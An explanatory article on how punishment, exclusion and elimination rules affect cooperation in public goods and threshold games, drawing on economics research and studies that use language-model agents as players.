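# Consequence Rules for Failed Contributions: How Punishment and Elimination Affect Cooperation in Groups of Agents

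## The contribution problem and what a consequence rule decides

A consequence rule determines who bears a loss, and how large it is, when members of a group contribute too little to something they share. Groups need such rules because of free-riding, which means contributing little or nothing while benefiting from what others contribute. A sports club that is short of dues could suspend the members who owe money, or it could close to everyone until it has collected the full amount. Suspension is individually triggered because it depends on a member's own contribution, while closure is group-triggered because it depends on the total. Under closure, even members who paid on time lose access to the club.

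Researchers study the problem mostly through games that people play for money. Over 2,500 papers cover punishment in one such game, the public goods game, according to MIT Sloan's *Integrative experiment design reveals hidden patterns in decades-old social science research* (2026). More recently, researchers have run the same kinds of games with language-model agents, AI programs that choose each move by generating text.

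### The public goods game

In a public goods game each member of a group receives some tokens and decides how many to keep and how many to contribute. The experimenter multiplies the contributions and divides the product equally among all members, whoever paid. Fehr and Gächter (1999), in *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments*, write the earnings of member i as

π_i = y − g_i + a(g_1 + g_2 + … + g_n), with 0 < a < 1 < na

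where y is the endowment, g_i is the member's own contribution and n is the number of members. The remaining term, a, is the marginal return: what a contributor personally gets back from each token contributed. The two inequalities create the dilemma. Because a is below 1, a member does better by keeping a token than by contributing it. Because na is above 1, the group as a whole does better if the member contributes it.

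Fehr and Gächter used groups of four, gave each member 20 tokens and set the marginal return at 0.4, which is equivalent to multiplying the pot by 1.6 and splitting it equally. *Towards a Biopsychological Understanding of Costly Punishment* uses the same numbers. If all four members contribute everything, each receives 0.4 × 80 = 32 tokens. If all four keep everything, each has 20. If three contribute everything and one keeps everything, the free-rider ends up with 20 + 0.4 × 60 = 44 tokens and each contributor with 24.

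Contributing all 20 tokens therefore costs a member 12, whatever the others do. The member's earnings fall from 44 to 32 if the other three contribute everything, and from 20 to 8 if they contribute nothing. This makes keeping everything a dominant strategy.

Without punishment, people tend to contribute at first, but many eventually stop. Fehr and Gächter cite a survey by Fehr and Schmidt of 12 experiments without punishment. Average contributions in the first periods were between 40 and 60 percent of the endowment, but by the final period 73 percent of the 1,042 participants contributed nothing.

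### Thresholds and volunteers

A threshold game models shared projects that are worth nothing until they are complete. The group succeeds only if its total contributions reach a set amount. *Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation* describes one laboratory version, the collective-risk game of Milinski and colleagues. Six people receive €40 each, and in each of ten rounds every person pays €0, €2 or €4 toward a group target of €120. If the group reaches the target, they all keep the money they have left. If it doesn't, they lose it with a probability that the experimenters set at 10, 50 or 90 percent.

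When one member's contribution decides whether the group reaches the threshold, that member has a reason to pay if the loss from failure is heavy and likely enough. Suppose the other five members pay €100 between them, and the sixth chooses between paying €20 and paying nothing. Paying leaves the sixth member with €20 for certain. At a 90 percent risk of loss, refusing leaves €40 with one chance in ten, or €4 on average, so even a purely selfish member should pay. At a 50 percent risk the two options are worth the same, and at 10 percent refusing is worth €36 on average. *Cooperation in Threshold Public Projects with Binary Actions* (2021) models this position formally as the "pivotal participation game". Each member contributes a whole endowment or nothing, and a set of contributors is stable only if none of them would gain by withdrawing.

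That reason to contribute depends on the others doing their part. A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices in which no member can gain by changing only their own choice, and threshold games can have two kinds. *Avatar Exposure and Strategic Coordination in Virtual Reality* (2026) identifies both in a two-player recycling game. In one equilibrium, neither player recycles anything and each earns €14.20. In the other kind, the contributions add up to exactly the threshold, so a player who recycled less would make the pair miss it, and a player who recycled more would get nothing for the extra effort. Many divisions of the work add up to exactly the threshold, and only one of them is equal, at 42 items each, so two willing players can still fail because they expect different divisions.

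The volunteer's dilemma, which Diekmann described in 1985, is a threshold game in which one contributor is enough. For example, someone has to clean a shared kitchen, but each person would rather someone else did it. *Shared rewarding overcomes defection traps in generalized volunteer's dilemmas* (Chen, Gross and Dieckmann, 2013) extends the game to a group of N members and a task that needs k volunteers. Each member starts with 1. Volunteers lose c whether or not the task succeeds, and if it fails, every member loses a larger amount, L. A volunteer therefore ends with 1 − c if the task succeeds and 1 − c − L if it fails, while a member who stays out ends with 1 or 1 − L. Staying out is better by c unless exactly k − 1 others volunteer, in which case volunteering is better by L − c.

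With k = 1, their model settles at a share of volunteers equal to 1 − (c/L)^(1/(N−1)). If members lose a quarter as much by volunteering as they do when the group fails, that share is 37 percent in a group of four and 14 percent in a group of ten, and the chance that nobody volunteers rises from about 16 to about 21 percent. A task that needs two or more volunteers can also create what they call a defection trap. A population that starts with no volunteers stays that way, because a lone volunteer loses c and changes nothing. The same population could have sustained a substantial share of volunteers if it had started with enough of them.

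### Four choices in any rule

A consequence rule for one of these games has to specify four things. The first is the trigger, which can be the group's shortfall or a member's own. The second is who bears the loss: everyone, a member drawn by lot, a member singled out by wealth or votes, or the member who contributed too little. The third is how heavy the loss is and whether it escalates with repetition. Exclusion shuts a member out for a time or from one benefit, whereas elimination removes the member for good. The fourth is who decides when the loss falls and on whom, and enforcement may cost something.

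Many rules are applied automatically. In *Individual differences in behavioural inhibition explain free riding in public good games*, a computer compares each player's average contribution with the others' and may fine a player who gave less. Fehr and Gächter instead let group members impose the fines. After seeing one another's contributions, each member could assign up to ten points to any other member. Each point cut the target's earnings for that period by a tenth, and the sender paid 1 token for one point, rising to 30 tokens for ten.

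In the worked case above, the free-rider has 44 tokens. If each of the three contributors assigns one punishment point, that falls to 30.8, which is less than the 32 the free-rider would have earned by contributing. But each contributor could save a token by leaving the punishment to the other two. If one does, the free-rider keeps 35.2 and is better off for not having contributed. In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) gave language-model agents a similar power, with each token spent removing 3 from the target. They call this a second-order dilemma because an agent benefits from enforcement but may prefer that others bear its cost.

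*Institutional Red-Teaming* (Chen, 2026) gives exact definitions of the group-triggered rules. Three language-model agents play a threshold game over three rounds, and their contributions accumulate in a common fund. If a round before the last one fails, the rule in force removes one agent, except under the all-or-nothing rule, which removes nobody. A removed agent forfeits whatever it still holds. If the fund is short after the last round, all the remaining agents are eliminated under every rule. The table compares these rules with the individually triggered ones.

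| Rule | Trigger | Who bears the loss | Weight | Who decides and pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All-or-nothing | Group total short at the end of the game | Every member | Total loss; nothing before the end | Automatic; enforcement is free |
| Random elimination | Group total short after a round | One member, by lot | Elimination; another member after each further failure | Automatic; enforcement is free |
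| Vote-based elimination | Group total short after a round | The member with the most votes | Elimination; another member after each further failure | Members decide; voting is free |
| Poorest-eliminated | Group total short after a round | The member with the fewest resources left | Elimination; another member after each further failure | Automatic; enforcement is free |
| Richest-eliminated | Group total short after a round | The member with the most resources left | Elimination; another member after each further failure | Automatic; enforcement is free |
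| Lowest-contributor exclusion | A member's own contribution ranks last | That member | Loss of the group's return or of the place in the group | Usually automatic, by rank |
| Fine by fellow members | A member's own contribution, as others judge it | Whomever the others choose to fine | Depends on how much the others spend | Each member decides and pays |
| Graduated penalty | A member's own violation | That member | Small at first; grows with the number or gravity of violations | Varies with the institution |

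Chen describes the group-triggered rules by three properties that mostly refine the question of who bears the loss. Concentration is how sharply the expected loss falls on one agent. Identity salience is whether the rule points to a recognisable target, such as the poorest agent, before anyone has moved. Incidence is whether the loss falls on poorer or richer agents. The poorest-eliminated and richest-eliminated rules have the same concentration and salience and differ only in incidence. Under a vote, incidence depends on how the agents vote.

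A group-triggered rule can remove a member who contributed everything they had. Suppose three members have 4 tokens each and the threshold is 9. Two contribute all 4 and the third contributes nothing, so the round fails with 8 tokens in the fund. Random elimination then removes a full contributor in two cases out of three. The poorest-eliminated rule is certain to remove one, because both contributors have nothing left while the free-rider still has 4 tokens. The free-rider can then add the missing token in the next round and survive with 3.

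In this example the richest-eliminated rule removes the free-rider, but only because the three members started with equal wealth. If they instead start with 2, 2 and 8 tokens and face a threshold of 6, their shares in proportion to wealth are 1, 1 and 4. If the richest member contributes its 4, one of the others contributes 1, and the last contributes nothing, the fund reaches 5 and misses the threshold. The rule then eliminates the richest member, which supplied four fifths of the fund, because it still has 4 tokens while the others have 1 and 2.

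Under random elimination, contributing helps a member only by making the round more likely to succeed. If the round fails, every member has the same chance of being eliminated. Lowest-contributor exclusion and graduated penalties depend on what each member contributed, so a member can avoid them by contributing enough. Exclusion by rank is the cruder of the two because somebody always ranks last, even if the difference is small. If three members contribute 20 tokens and the fourth contributes 19, the fourth is the lowest contributor.

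### Measuring whether a rule works

The simplest measure of cooperation is contributions, usually as a share of the endowment. Counts of free-riders are less comparable across studies because the cut-offs differ. Fehr and Gächter define a free-rider as anyone who contributed nothing in more than five of ten periods without punishment, while Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues count any agent that contributes 5 tokens or fewer out of 20.

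In a threshold game, the success rate (the share of groups that reach the threshold) matters more than contributions, and the two can move differently. *Evolutionary Dynamics of Strategic Behavior in a Collective-Risk Dilemma* reports that a high risk of loss raised contributions in the Milinski experiment, yet most groups missed the target by a small margin. Narrowly missing the target leaves players worse off than contributing nothing. If six players stop at a total of €118, each has a little over €20 left and, at a 90 percent risk of losing it, can expect to keep about €2, compared with €4 if none of them had contributed.

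Where rules eliminate members, researchers also count survivors. Chen reports fatality, the average fraction of the group eliminated by the end of a game. A group can succeed and still have a high fatality. In the first example above, the three members reach their threshold of 9 after losing one of the two who contributed in full, so the group succeeds with a fatality of one third. An average of one third over many games could also mean that a third of the groups lost every member and the rest lost none. Chen therefore counts separately how often the poorest agent is among those eliminated.

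Evaluating fines requires a fourth measure, earnings net of punishment costs, because a fine destroys tokens belonging to both the punisher and the punished. In the four-person game with one free-rider, the group earns 116 tokens before any fines. If each contributor assigns the free-rider one punishment point, the free-rider loses 13.2 tokens and the contributors lose a total of 3, which leaves 99.8. Contributions are 75 percent of the endowment with or without the fines. *Integrative Experiments Identify How Punishment Impacts Welfare in Public Goods Games* (Alsobay, Rand and colleagues, 2025) uses a measure called normalized efficiency, which scales a group's earnings so that 0 means nobody contributed and 1 means everybody contributed in full, with no punishment costs in either case. In this game, 0 corresponds to 80 tokens and 1 to 128, so the fines lower the score from 0.75 to 0.41.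 The group can recover this loss only if the fines raise later contributions.

Whether the option to punish raises a group's earnings depends heavily on the setting. Across the first 320 of the 360 experimental conditions that Alsobay and colleagues ran, it raised average contributions from 73 to 80 percent of the endowment but lowered normalized efficiency from 0.71 to 0.63. The effect on efficiency ranged from a 44 percent fall in some groups of conditions to a 43 percent rise in others. The length of the game also matters. In the first period of Fehr and Gächter's ten-period experiments, groups that could punish earned roughly 40 percent less than groups that could not, but in the last period they earned 10 to 20 percent more.

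## What theory predicts when the whole group's failure triggers the loss

A manager may see what a team produced but not how hard each person worked, and a regulator may measure the pollution in a river but not what each factory discharged. Neither can single out the free-rider, so any penalty has to depend on the group's total. Economists call this problem moral hazard in teams, and the standard treatment is Holmström's *Moral Hazard in Teams* (1982). Its central result is that a penalty on everyone can make full effort an equilibrium, but only if the money the members forfeit leaves the group.

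### Penalties on everyone

The four-person public goods game, with 20 tokens each and a marginal return of 0.4, shows why a group penalty has to take money out of the group. Suppose all four members contribute everything. A member who then withholds one token gains that token, so the rule has to cut that member's payout from the pot by at least 1 to prevent this. Because nobody knows who withheld the token, the rule has to cut all four payouts by at least 1, or 4 in total. But withholding one token shrinks the pot by only 1.6. If the rule always pays out the whole pot, total payouts also fall by only 1.6, so at least one member gains by withholding.

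Holmström proved this for every rule that divides the whole output among the members, a condition economists call budget balance. Border's lecture notes, *Moral hazard in teams* (2004), work through the general proof. Each of n members chooses how much effort to make, and the efficient efforts are those that maximise the team's output minus everyone's effort costs. At those efforts, a little more work by any member would add as much to output as it costs. A member who works slightly less, so that output falls by a small amount ε, therefore saves about ε in effort costs. To deter every member from doing this, the rule must cut each member's pay by about ε when output falls by ε, or about nε in total. Under budget balance, total pay falls by exactly ε, so the rule fails whenever n is more than 1. The proof also covers rules under which pay jumps at some level of output.

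Border then drops budget balance and gives a rule that makes efficient output an equilibrium. Each member receives a fixed amount if output reaches the efficient level and nothing if it doesn't. The amount has to exceed the cost of the member's effort, and the payments can't total more than the team produces. In the token game, the rule could pay each member 32 tokens if the pot is full and nothing if even one token is missing. A member who withholds then ends up with at most the 20 tokens it kept, so full contribution is an equilibrium. Zero contribution is also an equilibrium, because a lone contributor gives up 20 tokens and gets nothing back.

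In his Nobel lecture, *Pay For Performance and Beyond*, Holmström (2016) gives two conditions under which a harsh penalty works on a single worker. Full effort must guarantee that the worker avoids the penalty, and low output must prove that the worker slacked. Penalizing a whole team weakens both conditions. Full effort protects a member only if everyone else also gives full effort, and a shortfall proves that someone slacked but not who.

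Rasmusen (1987), in *Moral hazard in risk-averse teams*, also describes a commitment problem. If output falls just short, every member would rather abandon the agreement and share the output than lose all of it. The members can commit themselves by promising the forfeited output to an outsider, who will insist on collecting it. Holmström saw this as a role for a firm's owner, and as an advantage of firms over partnerships that divide everything among the partners. But Rasmusen points out that the outsider profits when the team fails and so has an interest in making it fail.

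### Penalties by lot

Rasmusen's alternative keeps the money in the group and uses a lottery as the deterrent. Under his "scapegoat" contract, if output falls short, one randomly chosen member is penalized and the others share the proceeds. Under his "massacre" contract, everyone is penalized except one randomly chosen member, who takes the entire output.

In the token game, suppose one member withholds all 20 tokens, leaving a pot of 96. An equal split would give each member 24. Under a scapegoat contract, one member gets nothing and the other three get 32 each. Under a massacre contract, one member gets all 96 and the rest get nothing. A member can still expect 24 on average under either contract. With the 20 tokens it kept, the free-rider averages 44, compared with 32 for contributing. A risk-neutral member, who cares only about the average, would therefore withhold.

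A risk-averse member may respond differently to the two contracts. Suppose a member values every doubling of its tokens equally, which is a common way to model risk aversion. Under the scapegoat contract, a free-rider ends up with 20 tokens one time in four and 52 otherwise. This member values that gamble the same as a certain 41 tokens or so, so it still prefers withholding to contributing. Under the massacre contract, a free-rider ends up with 20 tokens three times in four and 116 otherwise. The member values that gamble at only about 31 tokens, so it contributes.

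More generally, Rasmusen proves that if any budget-balanced contract can sustain efficient effort, the massacre contract can, because no other contract exposes a shirker to a riskier gamble with the same average. He also proves that a random penalty will work if members are risk-averse enough or have enough wealth to lose. Randomness doesn't help in this way when an outsider can keep the forfeited money. In his lecture, Holmström explains why for the case of an employer and one worker. A risk-averse worker would accept a smaller sure payment instead of a gamble, so the employer saves money by dropping the gamble.

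The main weakness of Rasmusen's model is that output depends only on effort, so no one is penalized if everyone complies. In practice, a bad harvest or a broken machine can also cause a shortfall, and the massacre contract would then punish all but one member even if no one had shirked. Rasmusen concedes that the contract's superiority "might well disappear" in that case. His contracts also allow other equilibria, since a member who expects someone else to shirk may shirk as well.

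The lottery's timing also matters. After a shortfall but before the draw, all members would prefer to cancel the lottery and share the output. After the draw, those who gained will block any change. Rasmusen therefore suggests holding the draw immediately and automatically, or before anyone knows the output. With the earlier draw, a member who objects reveals that it has not complied, because the lottery can't hurt a group in which everyone has complied.

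Environmental economists disputed whether random fines need risk-averse members. Xepapadeas (1991) considered a regulator who can measure only total pollution and subsidises firms for cutting emissions. If the total cut falls short, the regulator fines one firm at random and gives the money to the others. Xepapadeas assumed risk-neutral firms, but his result then contradicts Holmström's theorem because the fine never leaves the group. Alpízar, Requate and Schram (2004), in *Collective versus Random Fining*, describe two ways to repair the scheme. Kritikos (1993) showed that it works for risk-neutral firms if the regulator doesn't pass the fine on to the other firms. Herriges, Govindasamy and Shogren (1992), in *Budget Balancing Incentive Mechanisms*, kept the redistribution and showed that it can work if firms are sufficiently risk-averse.

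Both repairs are easy to check in Alpízar and colleagues' two-firm game. Each firm starts with a profit of 34 and can cut its emissions by 0, 1, 2 or 3 units, at a total cost of 0, 20, 60 or 120. The regulator wants a combined cut of 4 units and pays a subsidy of 50 per unit, which the firms share equally if they reach the target. If they miss it, a coin toss decides which firm pays a fine of 34 and receives no subsidy, and the other firm receives the whole subsidy.

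If both firms cut 2 units, each earns 34 − 60 + 100 = 74. A firm that cuts only 1 unit while the other cuts 2 gets −20 if it loses the toss and 164 if it wins, or 72 on average, so complying is better by only 2. If the winner also received the loser's fine, winning would be worth 198 and the average would rise to 89, so a risk-neutral firm would stop complying. A larger fine wouldn't help, because each firm would be as likely to receive it as to pay it. A sufficiently risk-averse firm would still prefer a certain 74 to an even chance of −20 or 198.

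Alpízar and colleagues also designed a collective version, in which the regulator deducts a fine of 34 from the total subsidy before the firms split it. Average payoffs are identical in the two versions, so risk-neutral firms face the same game in both. Each version also has a second equilibrium, in which each firm cuts 1 unit and earns 47. Neither firm would gain from cutting 2 alone, because the total would still be short. When people played the game, they reached the better equilibrium less often than the theory predicts.

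### Exclusion in proportion to the shortfall

The penalties so far depend on whether the group meets a target. A rule can instead make a penalty more likely as the shortfall grows. Fatas, Morales and Ubeda (2010) studied such a rule in *Blind justice*. Each member keeps its share of the group's return with probability R, a measure of group performance from 0 to 1, and otherwise gets nothing from the group account. In *Blind fines in cooperatives*, Fatas, Jimenez-Jimenez and Morales (2010) proposed a similar rule for farm cooperatives, whose members all benefit from high-quality produce but each pay for their own quality. The better the cooperative's overall quality, the less likely it is to exclude any member.

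How strong an incentive this gives depends on the marginal return. Let R be total contributions divided by the maximum possible, and suppose that forfeited shares leave the group. There are n members with y tokens each, and the marginal return is a. If everyone else contributes in full and one member contributes g, the total is G = (n − 1)y + g and R is G/(ny). The member's average earnings are

y − g + R × aG = y − g + aG²/(ny)

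A free-rider under this rule loses twice, because withholding shrinks both the pot and the chance of getting a share of it. That is why G appears squared. The square also means that earnings curve upward as g changes, so the member's best choice is always to contribute everything or nothing. Contributing everything yields any. Contributing nothing yields y + a(n − 1)²y/n. Full contribution is therefore an equilibrium only if

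an ≥ 1 + a(n − 1)²/n, or a ≥ n/(2n − 1)

The rule lowers the minimum marginal return required from 1 to 0.67 for groups of two, 0.57 for groups of four and 0.53 for groups of ten. The minimum approaches one half as groups grow, so the marginal return of 0.4 in Fehr and Gächter's experiments is too low at any group size.

With four members, 20 tokens each and a marginal return of 0.5, everyone earns 0.5 × 80 = 40 if all contribute in full. A member who contributes nothing while the others contribute in full keeps 20 tokens and has a three-in-four chance of a share worth 30, for an average of 42.5, so full contribution is not an equilibrium. At a marginal return of 0.6, full contribution is narrowly an equilibrium, because it yields 48 and contributing nothing yields an average of 47.

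Between 0.5 and 0.57, the rule deters small violations but not large ones. At 0.55, withholding one token lowers a member's average earnings from 44 to 43.9, but withholding all 20 raises them to 44.75.

Even when the marginal return is above 0.57, cooperation under this rule depends on nearly everyone taking part. At a marginal return of 0.6, a member does better by contributing everything only if the other three contribute at least 57 of their combined 60 tokens. If they contribute nothing, a member who contributes 20 has a one-in-four chance of receiving a share worth 12, or 3 tokens on average. Everyone contributing nothing is therefore also an equilibrium.

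The derivation also assumes that the other members don't receive the forfeited shares and that members are risk-neutral, the two assumptions at issue in the dispute over random fines. If the other members received the forfeited shares, a free-rider in the 0.5 example would average about 50 tokens rather than 42.5, and the incentive to contribute would almost vanish. Risk aversion strengthens that incentive. A member who counts every doubling as an equal gain would value free-riding in that example at slightly less than the 40 tokens from contributing. In Fatas, Morales and Ubeda's experiment, random exclusion raised cooperation significantly but didn't bring it to full contribution.

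### Elimination in a threshold game

The penalties above apply after the group has finished producing. In Chen's threshold game, members can be eliminated while the group still needs their resources, and an eliminated member forfeits whatever it hasn't yet contributed to the fund. The threshold never exceeds the members' combined starting resources, and the game ends as soon as the fund reaches it.

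Chen assumes that a member's payoff is the resources it has left at the end, plus a bonus, M, if it survives. M is larger than all the resources in the game combined, so members put survival first and try to save resources only when doing so doesn't endanger them.

Suppose three members hold 1, 5 and 6, the threshold is 10, and there are three rounds. If they contribute a total of 10 in the first round, all three survive under every rule. If nobody contributes in the first round, their prospects depend on whom the rule removes.

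| Removed after round one | Rule | Resources left | Can the survivors reach 10? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | All-or-nothing | 12 | Yes |
| The member with 1 | Poorest-eliminated; possible by lot or vote | 11 | Yes |
| The member with 5 | Possible by lot or vote | 7 | No |
| The member with 6 | Richest-eliminated; possible by lot or vote | 6 | No |

Under the poorest-eliminated rule, the two richer members can save themselves by letting the third be eliminated, which makes this a stable outcome. The poorest can't prevent it, since contributing its single unit would leave it with nothing and still the poorest. Neither of the others can prevent it alone. If the member with 6 contributed everything, the fund would still be 4 short, and that member would become the poorest and be eliminated instead. But the two survivors still have to contribute 10 between them in the next round, the same amount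 that would have saved all three without any help from the poorest.

Their own cooperation in the second round is also fragile. If each is due to pay 5 and only the member who started with 5 does so, that member has nothing left and the rule removes it. The other can then pay the missing 5 in the last round and finish with 1, the same as if it had cooperated, so it loses nothing by not paying in the second round.

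Under random elimination, a first round without payments leads to disaster with probability 2/3, because the remaining members can reach 10 only if the poorest is eliminated. If the richest member pays its 6 in that round, the money stays in the fund even if that member is eliminated. Disaster then follows only if the member with 5 is eliminated, so its probability falls to 1/3. The payment protects only the other members, because the richest survives only if the poorest is eliminated, a 1/3 chance whether or not it pays.

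A vote saves anyone only if it removes the poorest member, which the two richer members have enough votes to do. The two poorer members could instead vote out the richest, but that would guarantee their own loss.

The all-or-nothing rule keeps all 12 units available, but the members may never contribute them. If every member plans to contribute nothing in any round, whatever the others do, nobody survives. Even the richest member could add at most 6 units by changing its plan alone, and the fund would still fall short of 10. No member can gain by such a change, so this is a Nash equilibrium. It resembles the defection trap that Chen and colleagues found in tasks that need two or more volunteers.

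However, this equilibrium depends on a plan to contribute nothing whatever happens, which one member wouldn't carry out. If the richest member pays 6 in the first round, the fund needs only 4 more, which the member with 5 can cover alone. In the last round, that member will pay whatever is still missing, because otherwise it will be eliminated. Foreseeing this, the richest member does better to pay 6 early and survive with nothing than to wait for certain elimination. The equilibrium is therefore not subgame-perfect, which would require every member's plan to remain its best choice after any possible course of play.

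Chen says only that such play is "not in general subgame-perfect", and there are exceptions. Suppose three members hold 4 each, the threshold is 12 and there are only two rounds. If one member contributes 4 in the first round, the fund still needs 8. Neither of the others can cover that alone, so each may refuse because it expects the other to refuse. A third round removes this exception, because a second member can contribute 4 in round two and the third will then contribute the last 4 to save itself.

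### The predicted failure of each rule

Chen predicts a characteristic failure for each of the five rules. These are qualitative predictions about incentives, not theorems, and only some of them held in Chen's tests of language models.

Chen predicts a diffuse collapse under the all-or-nothing rule. Members lose nothing by withholding before the last round, so they wait for one another to contribute and may all be eliminated together, even though they had enough to succeed. The argument about early contributions shows that members who reason far enough ahead can avoid this, so the prediction applies to members who don't, or who doubt that the others will.

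Random elimination should lead to what Chen calls lottery fatalism, in which members may keep their resources and gamble because contributing doesn't change their chance of being drawn. But Chen also expects the rule to favour cooperation, because members can't know in advance who will be eliminated and so can't plan around a particular victim. The theory doesn't predict which effect is stronger.

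When members vote on whom to eliminate, Chen expects them to hold on to their resources as bargaining power instead of contributing, and to try to survive by winning the vote. Each elimination then destroys resources, which makes the threshold harder to reach. Because the rule doesn't specify who is eliminated, the result should depend heavily on how each group coordinates.

Theory predicts that the poorest-eliminated rule fails when the other members sacrifice the poorest one. Contributing makes a member poorer, so generous members risk becoming the poorest, and others hold back to avoid that. The risk of a sacrifice is greatest when the poorest member can't meet the threshold alone but the others can meet it without that member, as in the example with 1, 5 and 6.

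Under the richest-eliminated rule, Chen predicts that members will contribute to avoid being the richest rather than to reach the threshold. In the same example, the richest member could contribute 2 in the first round and drop to 4, so the rule would instead eliminate the member with 5 and destroy its 5 units. The fund and the two survivors would then have only 7 units in total, so the originally richest member would only delay its elimination. Chen calls this failure "capacity destruction". The rule can protect everyone if the richest member can meet the threshold alone. With resources of 1, 2 and 9 and a threshold of 6, the richest can contribute 6 at once, keep 3 and end the game before anyone is eliminated.

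## What theory predicts when a member's own conduct triggers the loss

If a group can see what each member contributed, it can penalize a free-rider and leave everyone else alone. The penalty then has to outweigh only what that one member gained. In the token game with a marginal return of 0.4, a member who withholds a token keeps 1 and gives up 0.4 from the pot, a gain of 0.6. A fine for each withheld token deters this if

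p × f ≥ 1 − a

where f is the fine, p is the chance that the group detects the withholding and a is the marginal return. If detection is certain, a fine of 0.6 cancels the gain and any larger fine makes contributing the better choice. If the group detects only half of all withholding, the fine has to be 1.2.

A member gains 0.6 by withholding whatever the others do, so a large enough fine for withholding makes full contribution a dominant strategy. Group penalties usually leave a second equilibrium in which members free-ride because they expect others to.

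Li, Liu and Tu (2026), in *Mathematical Modeling of Common-Pool Resources*, give the same condition for a single choice between cooperating and defecting, and infer that a group that monitors often can keep its sanctions low. A group that monitors rarely can make up for it with heavier sanctions only up to a point, because a member can't lose more than it has. A member who withholds all 20 tokens gains 12, and ends up with 44 if the others contribute everything. Even if the group confiscates all 44, it has to catch at least 27 percent of free-riders to deter them. If the others contribute nothing, the free-rider has only 20 tokens to lose, and the group has to catch at least 60 percent.

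### Excluding the lowest contributor

A group can also deter free-riding by withholding a member's share of the pot. *Excludability* (Croson, Fatas and colleagues, 2015) analyses a rule that withholds the share of whoever contributed least. Members who tie for last all lose their shares, unless every member contributed the same amount.

If all four members contribute 20 tokens, each earns 32. If one of them instead contributes nothing, it keeps its 20 tokens but gets nothing from the pot, so it earns 20 instead of the 44 it would earn without the rule. A member that withholds a single token does even worse, because it keeps 1 token and loses a share worth 31.6.

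The deterrent doesn't reduce the group's earnings as long as everyone contributes equally, because ties are exempt from exclusion. If the rule always excluded someone and broke ties by lot, full contributors would average 24 tokens instead of 32. The group also doesn't need to set a minimum contribution, since it only has to rank contributions.

Universal free-riding also remains an equilibrium because of the exemption. If nobody contributes, all four members tie and keep their 20 tokens. A member who contributed one token would get back 0.4 and end up with 19.4. Every equal level of contribution is an equilibrium. If all four contribute g tokens, each earns 20 + 0.6g. A member who contributes less loses its share and can't end up with more than 20, and a member who contributes one token more loses 0.6.

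This changes if the rule gives the forfeited shares to the remaining members. When no one else contributes, a member who contributes one token leaves the other three tied for last, collects the whole pot of 1.6, and ends up with 20.6. At any equal level below 20, each member gains by contributing slightly more than the rest. Croson and colleagues prove that full contribution is then the only equilibrium. Their game has a marginal return of 0.5, but the argument also holds at 0.4. This doesn't contradict Holmström's theorem, even though the whole pot stays in the group, because the theorem covers only rules that depend solely on total output.

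Andreoni and Gee (2012), in *Gun for hire*, get a similar effect from fines. Members hire an enforcer who punishes only the least compliant member. As Croson and colleagues describe it, the enforcer sets the fine so that this member would rather have been second-lowest. If the lowest contributor gives 12 tokens and the next gives 15, the lowest gains 1.8 by giving 3 tokens less, so a fine slightly above 1.8 is enough. Since every member wants to avoid last place, contributions rise until everyone complies. An earlier working paper with the same title describes full compliance with minimal enforcement as the only equilibrium.

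Both schemes become much less effective if one member refuses to contribute regardless of the consequences. The other three can then avoid last place by contributing one token each, and they gain from withholding the rest. Redistributing that member's share doesn't solve this, because it raises the marginal return for the other three only to 0.53. A fine on every withheld token would still deter them.

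Exclusion can also produce too much effort in a volunteer's dilemma, because nobody wants to be excluded. Croson and colleagues model this with a game in which only the highest contribution counts and each member receives twice that amount. Under exclusion, the only equilibrium is for everyone to contribute in full. With 20 tokens each, the group then earns 160, compared with 220 if one member contributes and nobody is excluded.

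### Who pays for punishing

Rules that members enforce themselves encourage second-order free-riding, in which members contribute but leave the punishing to others. *The evolution of cooperation by social exclusion* (Sasaki and Uchida, 2012) compares fines and exclusion in a model of a large population whose members meet in random groups. Strategies that earn more than average spread because members tend to copy them.

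The model of fines has three strategies. Defectors contribute nothing, cooperators contribute but never punish, and punishers contribute and pay to fine each defector in their group. Suppose they play the four-person token game, each contributor gives all 20 tokens, and a punisher pays 1 token to take 8 from a defector. A lone punisher in a group with three defectors loses 12 tokens by contributing and 3 by punishing, so it ends with 5. Most defectors never meet a punisher and keep 20. In a population of only punishers and defectors, punishers earn more than defectors only if they make up over 56 percent of the population.

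Punishers may not last even after they drive out the defectors. Without defectors, nobody has to pay for punishment, so punishers and cooperators earn the same. A new defector can't spread as long as punishers make up more than half the population, because it can expect to lose more than 12 tokens in fines. But each time a defector appears, punishers pay to punish it, while cooperators pay nothing. The punishers' share therefore shrinks until it falls below half, when defectors can take over.

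Exclusion changes the outcome because an excluder can earn more than the defectors it shuts out. Suppose an excluder is alone in a group with three defectors. It contributes 20 tokens, pays 1 token to exclude each defector, and keeps the whole pot of 32. It ends up with 29 tokens and each defector with 20. Excluders can therefore spread even when they start out very rare, provided it costs less than 4 tokens to exclude one defector.

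Cooperators can still free-ride on excluders. In any group with cooperators, excluders and at least one defector, the cooperators earn more than the excluders because they get the larger shares without paying for the exclusion. But cooperators sometimes end up in groups with defectors and no excluder, where the defectors take part of the pot. With the numbers above, Sasaki and Uchida's formulas imply that excluders earn more on average than cooperators until excluders make up about 65 percent of the population. Cooperators earn more than defectors once excluders exceed about 21 percent. Occasional defectors therefore push the share of excluders well above the minimum needed to keep defection out.

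This result depends on several assumptions:

- **Detection is cheap.** If excluders have to pay for monitoring, cooperators always earn more than they do and exclusion can't sustain full cooperation.
- **Exclusion usually succeeds.** In the token game, defectors win at any cost of exclusion if an attempt to exclude one succeeds less than about 21 percent of the time.
- **An excluder can remove several defectors.** If it can remove only one of three, it has to share the pot with the other two and ends up with less than 10 tokens.
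- **Removal leaves the pot intact.** In Chen's threshold game, elimination can destroy resources instead.

The cost of exclusion also matters more in larger groups. If the contribution and the multiplier stay the same, a larger group lowers the highest cost per defector at which rare excluders can spread.

Monitoring creates a similar problem, and heavier fines don't necessarily solve it. Li and colleagues describe an irrigation game by Weissing and the political scientist Elinor Ostrom, in which an upstream farmer can steal water and a downstream farmer can pay to watch for theft. The upstream farmer gains by stealing if the downstream farmer never watches, but the downstream farmer gains nothing by paying to watch if the upstream farmer never steals. So in equilibrium, they steal and watch only some of the time.

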